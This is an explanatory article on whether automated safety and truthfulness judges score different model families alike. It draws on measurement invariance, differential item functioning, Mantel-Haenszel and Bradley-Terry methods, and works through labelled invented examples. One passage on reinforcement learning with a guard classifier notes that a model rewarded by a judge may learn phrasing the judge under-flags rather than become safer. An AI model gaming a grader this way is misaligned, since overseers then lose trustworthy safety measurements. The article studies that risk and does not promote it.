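# Do automated safety and truthfulness judges measure the same thing across model families?

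## How automated judges score safety and truthfulness

Language models produce far more text than people can grade, so developers and researchers use software for most of the grading when they measure how often a model gives dangerous help or gets facts wrong. Typically, a researcher gives the model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, runs each response through an automated judge, and reports the share of responses marked as harmful or correct. Researchers then compare that share with the shares for other models, often from other companies, and this comparison is fair only if the judge treats all the models alike.

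A *judge* is a language model or trained classifier that scores the output of another model, called the *generator*. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or training methods, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Most judges also belong to a family, because developers usually build them from existing language models. The *construct* is the property the researcher wants to measure, such as harmfulness or truthfulness.

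### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a response, usually with the prompt that led to it, because the same sentence about mixing two powders could come from a baking lesson or a bomb recipe. It may also receive a rubric (written grading rules) or a reference answer the researcher already trusts. Some safety filters never receive a response. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that classifies the user's request before any model answers it, so it is a guard model but not a judge of outputs.

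Automated judges return different kinds of output, the simplest being a binary label, safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists guard models that add a risk category, a flag for refusals, a numeric score or a written explanation. One of the judges in *CourtGuard* (2026) returns a reason and a whole number from 1 to 10.

Developers train some judges almost entirely for safety work. One example is Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. Its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), describes an input with three fields. The instruction sets the context and strictness, the query is one yes/no question, and the document contains the text under review. In one training example, the instruction specifies a strict moderator with little tolerance for borderline cases, and the query is whether the response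 promotes physical violence. In the document, a user asks how to make a weapon at home and an assistant declines to help, so the correct output is "no".

Shieldstral does not write an opinion. The software reads the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

With the default cut-off, a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the question is left open to the operator because definitions of safety differ between applications, and text that suits a cybersecurity tool may do harm on a mental-health platform.

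The other common kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of short factual answers, uses this kind of judge and provides 1,000 questions and an improved grading prompt. The research group Epoch AI uses that prompt for its public results page, also called *SimpleQA Verified*. A grader model checks whether each answer contains the right piece of information and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

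The three grades come from the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* defines an answer as correct when it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is graded correct, and so is a full sentence that adds the minutes of his goals. The grader doesn't need to know about football because the researcher supplies the answer. Judging whether a long essay is true without a reference is much harder.

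All of these judges use *pointwise* scoring, in which the judge gives a verdict on each response separately and the researcher averages the verdicts into a rate. In *pairwise* scoring, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the average is a win rate. A judge that is equally harsh on both responses has little effect on the win rate, but one that is harsher on one generator's writing will give that generator fewer wins. Pairwise scoring also doesn't measure the absolute rate, so a 60% win rate on safety could come from comparing two very safe models or two dangerous ones.

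### The construct behind the label

"Unsafe" can mean different things in different evaluations. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, human labellers rated responses to harmful requests from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The labellers considered whether the model complied and ignored whether its help would work, so malicious code that could never run still counted as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test that scores responses on whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. A poison recipe that doesn't work could therefore be harmful by the audit's definition but harmless by OpenAI's.

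Either definition is defensible, but if a judge follows one and the researcher reports the other, the resulting errors may affect some generators more than others. If one generator tends to comply but give worthless recipes, and another tends to refuse, a judge that scores compliance will overstate the practical danger of the first but not the second.

Truthfulness scores have the same problem. SimpleQA grades each answer on one fact, whereas OpenAI's system card also reports how often a response contains any factual error, which gives a long answer more chances to fail. A "not attempted" grade is neither true nor false, so a researcher who wants a single accuracy figure has to decide how to count it.

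### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's labels can differ from trusted labels in two ways: the judge can miss a positive or mark a negative as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive responses that the judge labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative responses that it labels correctly. "Positive" means harmful for a safety judge and correct for a truthfulness judge. A lenient safety judge therefore has low sensitivity, because it lets harmful responses through, whereas a lenient truthfulness judge has low specificity, because it passes wrong answers as correct.

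Together with the true rate, these two numbers determine the rate that a judge will report on average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use $\theta$ for the true rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity. Their formula, rearranged, is

$$E[\hat{p}] = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that the judge marks as positive. The first term counts the true positives that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. In safety work harmless responses often far outnumber harmful ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate can contribute more to the score than the real harm does.

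### How researchers validate a judge

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label a sample of responses and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. They tend to report the plain agreement rate, Cohen's kappa, or F1. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. F1 combines the share of actual positives that the judge identifies with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives one F1 score per benchmark.

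The sample usually mixes responses from several generators. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented software packages in model-written code, labelled 138 responses from different models and reported one agreement rate and one kappa for the judge across all of them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used much the same procedure on 320 responses, sampled to cover all the models under study. This is careful work by the field's standards, but researchers can sample every generator and still not compute the judge's error rates for each one.

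A practical reason for pooling responses across generators is that the sample for each one is often small. Splitting 300 human labels evenly among ten generators leaves 30 for each. If a tenth of those responses are harmful, only three are available to estimate the judge's sensitivity on that generator.

Overall agreement with human labels can be misleading even when all the responses come from one generator. If 10% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but detects no harmful responses. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that vet test questions. A validator that rarely objects looks accurate when most of the benchmark's labels are sound. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that pooling human raters can also make a judge look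 better than it is when the raters disagree with each other. Pooling generators hides a different problem, which is easiest to show with invented numbers.

### An illustration

Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers 10% of the time. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers from either model. It wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless answers and 15% of B's. These are the counts for 1,000 responses from each model:

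| Illustration, not data | Model A | Model B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Truly harmful | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless but flagged | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Reported harm rate | 13.5% | 22.5% | 18% |

Two equally harmful models receive scores nine percentage points apart, so a reader would conclude that B is much more harmful.

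Validation on the pooled sample would not reveal the problem. The judge correctly flags 180 of 200 harmful responses and clears 1,620 of 1,800 harmless ones, so its pooled sensitivity, specificity and agreement are all 90%. A second judge that also caught 90% of harmful responses, but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless responses from each model, would have the same pooled counts. No statistic computed from those counts, including kappa and F1, could distinguish the two judges, even though the second would flag 18% of responses from both A and B.

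If the judge has the 15% false-alarm rate on both models, it reports 22.5% for each. Both scores are more than double the true rate, but the models tie, as they should. This is general strictness, meaning that the judge over-flags harmless text regardless of which model wrote it. Qwen3Guard has a setting for strictness. It labels responses "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and its strict mode counts controversial responses as unsafe while its loose mode counts them as safe. Each mode applies the same rule to every generator.

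A judge that is equally strict with every model can distort the size of a gap without changing the order. If a model C gives harmful answers 20% of the time, the judge that wrongly flags 15% of every model's harmless answers gives C a harmful rate of 30%, against 22.5% for A and B. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, but C still ranks worst. The expected scores keep the true order as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 1.

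There is no such guarantee when a judge's strictness depends on the generator. If the first judge treated C as it treats A, wrongly flagging only 5% of harmless answers, C's reported rate would be 22%, just below B's 22.5%, although C gives harmful answers twice as often as B. Moving a single cut-off for all three models could not fix this.

### Where the difference matters

A judge measures the same thing across model families if it gives equally harmful or equally true responses the same score, whichever model wrote them. Psychometricians, who study the theory behind educational and psychological tests, call this condition measurement invariance. It can fail when researchers validate a judge on one model's outputs and then apply it to other models, a situation that *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls "model shift".

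Leaderboards depend on the condition most directly. Epoch AI's page uses one grading prompt for models from many developers, and readers take differences between scores as differences between models. Using the same judge for every model rules out differences between judges, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the judge in the illustration was also the same for A and B.

Developers deciding whether to release a model often compare it with their previous one. OpenAI's system card reports a "safe completion rate" for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors, and states that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable. Rescoring the old models with the current grader deals with that change, but if the new model writes in a way that the grader flags less readily, some of the apparent improvement will still come from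 the grader.

Such scores are only part of the case for releasing a model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI described its safety evaluations as one part of its deployment decisions. eWeek reported that an "autograder" produced the harmful-content scores in those evaluations. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a model-graded test in a similar supporting role. A model compares proposed diagnoses of engineering problems with the known causes, and the result counts as evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace research staff. This test measures capability, but a fixed threshold raises the same issue as a safety limit would. A company that refused to release any model with a reported harm rate above 15% would release model A and hold back model B.

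Training may be the most delicate use of a judge, because the judge's errors can change the generator. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for some outputs so that it produces more of them. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to reward a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the simplest version, a response earned 1 if the classifier rated both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. This training favours whatever the judge passes, which may be safer content or merely phrasing that the judge flags too rarely. It also changes the generator, so the judge's error rates measured before training may no longer hold afterwards. The Qwen team recognised part of this risk and replaced Qwen3Guard in the final safety evaluation with WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, and Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the generator's own family.

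## Measurement invariance and tests for differential item functioning

Exam boards face a similar problem. If one country's pupils do worse than another's on a translated maths question, they may know less maths, or the translation may have made the question harder. To tell which, psychometricians compare only people who are equal on what the test is meant to measure. The same reasoning applies to responses from different model families, though the analogy is imperfect.

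### The definition

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Write $X$ for the observed score, $\theta$ for the construct and $G$ for the group. The score is invariant if, for every value of $\theta$ and every group,

$$P(X \mid \theta, G) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

Once we know how harmful a response is ($\theta$), knowing which family wrote it should not help us predict its score. Families can still differ enormously in how harmful their responses are, because the condition only concerns responses with the same $\theta$.

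The condition applies to the whole distribution of scores, so equal averages are not enough to meet it. Suppose a judge gives a certain kind of mild response an average score of 0.3 whichever model family produced it, but the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one family and 0.2 for another. If the scores are roughly normal, a cut-off of 0.5 flags about 2% of the first family's mild responses and 16% of the second's.

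When both the label and the construct are yes-or-no, invariance means the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every family. The judge in the earlier illustration is not invariant, since its specificity was 95% for model A and 85% for model B.

Invariance doesn't guarantee that the judge measures the right thing. In *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) distinguish the construct, a theoretical idea, from the latent variable, a quantity the analyst estimates from scores. Tests of invariance deal only with the latent variable. A safety judge could apply the same standard to every model family and still score compliance when the researcher wanted to measure practical danger.

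### Levels of invariance

Testing the full definition directly is difficult, so researchers usually fit a model and check it piece by piece. Suppose a judge scores each response on several rubric criteria. The standard linear model for the score of response $i$ on criterion $j$ is

$$X_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how many points the score rises when $\theta$ rises by one unit. The *intercept* $\tau_j$ is the expected score when $\theta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. Researchers fit the model to each group, then constrain more of these parameters to be equal across groups at each step, and stop when the fit gets noticeably worse.

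| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | No scores yet |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as how steeply harm rises with the length of the prompt |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Group averages on the construct |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals | Individual scores, including scores near a cut-off |

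Wu and colleagues use invented numbers for American and Japanese students to show the effect of unequal parameters. If the intercept is 0 in both countries but the loading is 1.0 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan, an item score of 2 corresponds to an ability of 2 for an American student and 4 for a Japanese student. If both loadings are 1.0 but the intercepts are 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan, an item score of 5 corresponds to an ability of 3 for the American and 1 for the Japanese student. A judge that adds two points to everything one model family writes is equivalent to the second case.

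Metric invariance is already useful. As *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, explains, it lets researchers compare covariances and regression coefficients between groups. It doesn't let them compare averages, and a little algebra shows why. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the true average harmfulness of two families' responses. If the loadings are equal, the expected difference between their average scores is

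$$\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2 = (\tau_1 - \tau_2) + \lambda(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

The first term comes from the judge, and the second is the real difference between the families. The first term vanishes only when the intercepts are equal, so comparing group averages, as a leaderboard does, requires scalar invariance.

Invariance also seems to tend to break at the intercepts, at least in the data that Wu and colleagues analysed. They compared seven countries' 1999 results on an international maths test for 13- and 14-year-olds, in all 21 possible pairs. All 21 pairs passed the configural test and 19 passed the metric test, but only seven passed the scalar test. None of the 12 pairs that combined an English-speaking country with an East Asian one passed the scalar test. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2000 review in which 99% of applied studies had checked the loadings and 12% had checked the intercepts.

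Psychometricians disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Those who don't require it argue that unequal residual variances only make the scores noisier in one group, and that a comparison on the latent variable already allows for noise. Wu and colleagues reply that this holds only if the residuals are random. If part of the residual is a systematic reaction to something else, such as a judge's response to bullet points, it can bias the scores. Strict invariance also matters for a judge with a fixed cut-off because extra noise alone raised the flag rate from 2% to 16% in the example above.

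### Differential item functioning and impact

Invariance tests assess a whole set of items together, while tests for *differential item functioning* (DIF) assess items one at a time. Halpin treats the two as different approaches to the same issue in the workshop slides *Differential Item Functioning*. An item has DIF when people who are equal on the construct but belong to different groups have different chances of a given score. *Impact* is a real difference between the groups on the construct. Both produce a gap in the raw scores, and Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, summed up the remedy as the need to "compare the comparable".

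The raw gap between two groups' results on a question is a poor guide to DIF. Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* analyses a 31-question maths test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 7 the male students did better by 5.6 percentage points, but most of that gap disappeared once Briggs compared students with similar total scores, and what remained was not statistically significant. On question 12 the female students did better by only 3.1 points, yet the matched comparison showed moderate DIF in their favour.

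DIF can be the same across the whole range of $\theta$ or change along it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write the constant kind as one extra term in a standard model for yes-or-no items:

$$P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i, G_i) = \frac{e^{a_j\theta_i + d_j + \gamma_j G_i}}{1 + e^{a_j\theta_i + d_j + \gamma_j G_i}}$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, $a_j$ is the slope and $d_j$ sets how easy the item is. If $\gamma_j$ is not zero, the item has *uniform* DIF, and one group has an advantage at every level of $\theta$. If the slope $a_j$ differs between groups, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the advantage grows, shrinks or switches to the other group as $\theta$ rises. A safety judge that over-flags a family's mild responses and misses its most dangerous ones would have non-uniform DIF.

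DIF isn't proof of unfairness either. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), written for the Educational Testing Service, gives the example of a question on breast cancer in a nursing licence test. Women may find the question easier than men with the same overall score do, but it is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer. The same question might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Similarly, if a judge scores one model family lower for leaving out safety warnings, whether this is bias depends on whether a warning is supposed to make a response less harmful.

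### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

When these ideas are applied to judges, the group is the generator's model family, the items are prompts or rubric criteria, and the rater is the judge that scores each response. This is closer to an essay exam than a multiple-choice test, because someone has to mark the essays. Many-facet Rasch models, which include a separate severity parameter for each rater, come from that setting. In the simplest design, one judge applies one criterion, "is this response harmful?", to responses from two families.

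*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) proposed testing exam items with a method that Mantel and Haenszel had published in 1959 for studies of disease. The method compares a *reference* group with a *focal* group, the one whose treatment is in question. Here the groups are two model families, R and F. The analyst needs a trusted measure of $\theta$ for every response in order to sort the responses into strata, so that those within a stratum are about equally harmful. Exams generally use the total test score as this measure, and here it is a human rating of harm.

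Within each stratum the analyst counts how many responses from each family the judge flagged. In this invented example, each family has 200 responses that people rated borderline and 200 that they rated clearly harmful:

| Illustration, not data | Flagged | Not flagged | Odds of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, family R | 120 | 80 | 1.50 |
| Borderline, family F | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Clear, family R | 190 | 10 | 19.00 |
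| Clear, family F | 176 | 24 | 7.33 |

Dividing R's odds by F's gives an odds ratio of 2.25 in the borderline stratum and 2.59 in the clear one. A judge that treated the families alike would produce a ratio of about 1 in both.

The last step combines the strata into one ratio. For stratum $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of R's responses that the judge flagged and didn't flag, let $C_k$ and $D_k$ be the same numbers for F, and let $T_k$ be the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

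$$\hat{\alpha}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / T_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / T_k} = \frac{36 + 11.4}{16 + 4.4} \approx 2.32$$

At the same level of human-rated harm, the odds that the judge flags a response are about 2.3 times as high if R wrote it. The chi-squared statistic is about 21 on one degree of freedom, far more than chance would normally produce, provided the 800 responses are independent.

Matching is more clearly useful when the families differ in how harmful they are. Suppose F had written 100 borderline and 300 clearly harmful responses, and the judge flagged the same share of each kind as before. It would then flag 304 of F's 400 responses (76%) and 310 of R's (77.5%). F is more harmful and the judge is lenient towards it, but a reader who saw only the raw rates would conclude that the families are about equally harmful. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio only changes from 2.32 to 2.36.

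### The ETS size categories

An odds ratio is lopsided: doubling the odds gives 2 and halving them gives 0.5. ETS therefore takes the logarithm and multiplies by −2.35, which puts the result on its "delta" scale of item difficulty:

$$\Delta_{MH} = -2.35\ln(\hat{\alpha}_{MH}) = -2.35\ln(2.32) \approx -1.98$$

Zero now means no DIF, and equal effects in opposite directions have equal size. On an exam, a negative value means the question is harder for the focal group. In this example a "success" is a flag, so the negative value means the judge flags F's responses less often than equally harmful responses from R, which works in F's favour. The direction is easy to get wrong. Briggs's tutorial first states that an odds ratio above 1 favours the focal group, but then treats a ratio of 0.83 as favouring it, which is correct for its data.

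Zieky gives the ETS rules for sorting items by the absolute value of $\Delta_{MH}$. Category A, little or no DIF, holds items whose value is below 1.0 or not significantly different from zero. Category C, the largest DIF, requires a value of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1.0. Category B holds the remaining items. Delta values of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. The value of −1.98 in the example has a 95% confidence interval from about −2.8 to −1.1, so it falls in category C. ETS doesn't let test developers use a category C item unless the test needs it and reviewers find that the DIF is not a sign of bias.

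These categories probably shouldn't be applied to judges unchanged. An exam question is one of dozens, so a small amount of DIF barely moves the total, whereas a judge's single verdict is often the whole score. An odds ratio of 1.5 counts as category A, but it is enough to raise a flag rate from 50% to 60%, a large gap on a leaderboard. The lack of a C flag isn't very reassuring even for exams, since *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the C rule often misses DIF in large samples as well as small ones.

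Similar odds ratios can also hide very different gaps in flag rates, as they do for the two strata in the example. The gap is 20 percentage points for borderline responses (60% against 40%) but 7 points for clear ones (95% against 88%). A benchmark of mostly borderline prompts would therefore distort the comparison far more than one of mostly blatant prompts.

### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel works best when the DIF is roughly constant across strata. If a judge were harsher on R in one stratum and harsher on F by the same amount in another, the pooled ratio could be 1 and the analyst would miss both effects. The method also requires grouping responses into strata, which loses information if people have rated them on a fine scale.

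Logistic regression gets round both problems. The analyst models the log-odds of a flag as

$$\ln\frac{P(X=1)}{P(X=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,\theta G$$

with $G$ equal to 0 for the reference family and 1 for the focal family. The procedure is to fit a model with $\theta$ alone, add the group term, and then add the interaction $\theta G$, checking each time whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. If adding the group term helps, there is evidence of uniform DIF. If the interaction helps as well, the size of the DIF depends on how harmful the response is. Briggs applied this to a question that 27.8% of male and 16.4% of female students got right. The group term improved the fit clearly ($p < 0.001$) and the interaction added nothing ($p = 0.96$), so the DIF was uniform.

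For the invented judge data, the group coefficient without an interaction is about −0.84. Multiplying it by 2.35 gives −1.98 again, because both methods estimate the same log odds ratio. The interaction is −0.14 with a standard error of 0.44, which is no evidence of non-uniform DIF. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because the judge left only 34 clearly harmful responses unflagged and the estimate for that stratum depends heavily on them.

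Many judges return a rating instead of a yes or no. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluates methods for items with more than two score categories. One of them, the standardised mean difference, compares the groups' average ratings after matching and is easier to explain than an odds ratio.

### Where the analogy strains

Exam boards test thousands of people, but a model family might have only five members. Four hundred responses from a family provide less information than 400 examinees would, because responses from one model share its habits of phrasing and a judge may react to all of them in the same way. Suppose the 400 responses in the example came from four models, 100 from each, and that after matching, the verdicts on any one model's responses had a correlation of just 0.03. The usual correction for clustered samples multiplies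 the variance by $1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.03$, or about 4. The 400 responses then carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error doubles, and the result no longer falls in category C. If each family has only one model, no number of responses can separate the family's effect from that model's own quirks.

It is also unclear what population a sample of models represents. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a handful of base models. They also argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. Their argument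 concerns benchmarks used to measure traits like intelligence, but the same differences among the models being judged are a reason to test a judge on each family.

The analyst also has to estimate $\theta$. Exam analysts can match test-takers on total score because most of the questions are presumably fair. When one judge has marked everything, the total includes any leniency the analyst is looking for, so $\theta$ has to come from an outside measure, or *anchor*, such as blind human ratings.

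The outside measure also has to be fine enough to separate borderline from clearly harmful responses. Suppose a judge with no DIF flags 50% of borderline and 90% of clearly harmful responses from any family. One family's 200 harmful responses include 150 borderline and 50 clear ones, while another's include 50 borderline and 150 clear ones. If the human labels only record "harmful", the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 60% for the first family and 80% for the second, and an analyst would report bias where there is none. Recording two or three levels of severity in the human ratings would help a good deal.

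### Models as test takers

Researchers have begun to apply DIF methods to language models, but mostly to models as test-takers. The test questions have known answers, so these studies flag questions rather than judges.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared students with six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. They ran each chatbot 20 times and treated the 120 runs as "artificial students", which raises the independence problem described above. They also ran a good check, replacing the chatbots with random groups of human students 50 times so that any flag had to be a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many questions once or twice and a few in 8–10% of these repetitions. Logistic regression gave no false alarms on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged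 three chemistry questions that correlated poorly with the rest of the test.

Their tables for real chatbots show that both methods flagged the same 20 questions across the two tests, but disagreed on all of them about whether the chatbots or the students had the advantage. A reversed sign somewhere in the analysis seems more likely than 20 genuine reversals.

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, treats prompt configurations, such as the order of the answer options, as the groups to compare. Across five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations, scores depended strongly on the prompt, but only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty specific to those tasks.

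The largest DIF figures come from translated benchmarks. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on the 250 maths problems of MGSM, a benchmark in 11 languages. For each of the ten languages other than English, they tested whether a problem was harder or easier than in English, after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. On average, 48.3% of the tested problems showed significant DIF, with a range of 34% to 63% across the ten languages. The average shift was 1.14 logits (units of log-odds), or about 2.7 on the delta scale, well above the size threshold for category C. On Global MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, 31.8% of questions showed DIF.

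Chance alone doesn't explain rates like these. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of exam data and simulations, concludes that a sizeable share of flags may be false when only about 5% of a test's items are flagged, and 48% is far above that. Dhar and colleagues also corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. Translation very probably changes how hard particular questions are for these models.

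The figure covers only the problems tested for DIF, so it does not mean that half the benchmark is broken. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of problems with the most stable difficulty as anchors and tested the rest. If the anchors are sound, the share of all problems with DIF is nearer 36%. They chose the anchors from the same data, and their standard errors treat the 102 models as independent. If many of the models are close relatives that shift together, fewer problems should be flagged. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

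We also can't tell from frequent flags how far off the total scores are. Some problems get harder in translation and others easier, and these shifts can partly cancel in an average over 250 problems. Dhar and colleagues found that half of the MGSM problems, selected using results in one language, gave nearly the same model ranking in another language as the full test, with a median correlation of 0.949. But a random half of the problems gave about 0.96 in their within-language comparison, so the high correlation may only mean that 125 problems are enough to rank models. To learn whether the DIF changes a comparison, someone would have to add up the signed shifts.

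## Why judge scores alone cannot separate bias from quality

Tests for DIF need a trusted measure of how harmful or how true each response is, but often a researcher has only the judge's scores. If one family's responses score higher, the judge may favour that family or the responses may really be better. Running the same judge on more responses gives a more precise estimate of the gap between families, but that gap is still the sum of the judge's bias and the real difference in quality.

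### Different explanations for the same verdicts

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, work this out for pairwise judging. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. Each answer $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, and the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(\theta_a - \theta_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

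A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

To allow for bias, the analyst adds $c(x_a - x_b)$ inside the brackets, where $x$ is a visible feature of the answer. This could be its length, or an indicator equal to 1 for answers from a particular model family and 0 for the rest. The coefficient $c$ is positive if the judge favours answers with higher $x$. The full model also has a term $\kappa$ for the judge's preference for the answer shown first. Researchers can estimate $\kappa$ by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

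The judge's verdicts cannot determine $c$ in the same way. Take any number $\delta$, add $\delta x$ to every quality, and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The quantity inside the brackets becomes

$$\big[\theta_a - \theta_b + \delta(x_a - x_b)\big] + \big[c(x_a - x_b) - \delta(x_a - x_b)\big] = \theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b)$$

which is what it was before, so every predicted verdict stays the same. In this invented case, answer A comes from family R ($x = 0$), and B and C come from family F ($x = 1$):

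| Illustration, not data | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Bias towards F ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge favours F | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Judge is neutral | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Judge is harsher on F | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

In all three rows, B beats A 62% of the time, A beats C 62% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. A is the best answer in the first row, and B is best in the other two. In the third row, C is also better than A, although it usually loses to A.

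Xu and colleagues also showed the effect on real verdicts from four open-weight judges. They fixed $c$ at a series of values, refitted everything else each time, and recorded the log-likelihood (in nats), which measures how well the model explains the verdicts. If the verdicts contain any information about $c$, the log-likelihood should fall as $c$ moves away from its best value. They did this for 48 pools of answers, using three random draws at each of four pool sizes for each judge. Moving $c$ by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by 0.0000 nats in every pool, although the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a test. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not surprise a psychometrician.

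Adding more judges helps only with biases that differ between judges. A panel drawn from several families can reveal a judge that scores its own family unusually high, as in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), but comparing judges' scores can't reveal a bias they all share. Judges do seem to share some biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges with people who rated the same samples of model behaviour. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, against 0.44 for the human ratings. The judges' ratings also matched the models' descriptions of themselves in a way that the human ratings did not. A researcher without the human ratings could easily have taken that match as confirmation.

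### What a "debiased" score reflects

Software can still produce a single estimate of $c$ if the analyst adds a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any verdicts. Xu and colleagues used a common choice, in which the qualities and the bias both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Let $\varphi_i = \theta_i + cx_i$ be an answer's apparent quality, which the verdicts do determine, up to a constant. The estimate is then

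$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tau^{-2}}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ sets how tightly the prior holds the qualities near zero, and $\tau$ sets how far from zero the bias can plausibly be. The method treats whatever part of apparent quality goes along with the feature as bias. This is right if true quality is unrelated to the feature. If it is related, the "correction" removes real quality.

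The assumption can hide real differences in quality between model families. Suppose a pool has 15 answers from F and 15 from R. With the settings that Xu and colleagues used ($\lambda = 1$ and $\tau^{-2} = 0.1$), the formula attributes about 99% of the gap in average apparent quality between the families to the judge, so the corrected ranking would show them as nearly equal even if F's answers were far better. The method can also miss a bias completely. In the three-answer example, F's answers have the same average apparent quality as A, so the estimate of $c$ is zero even if the first row of the table is true.

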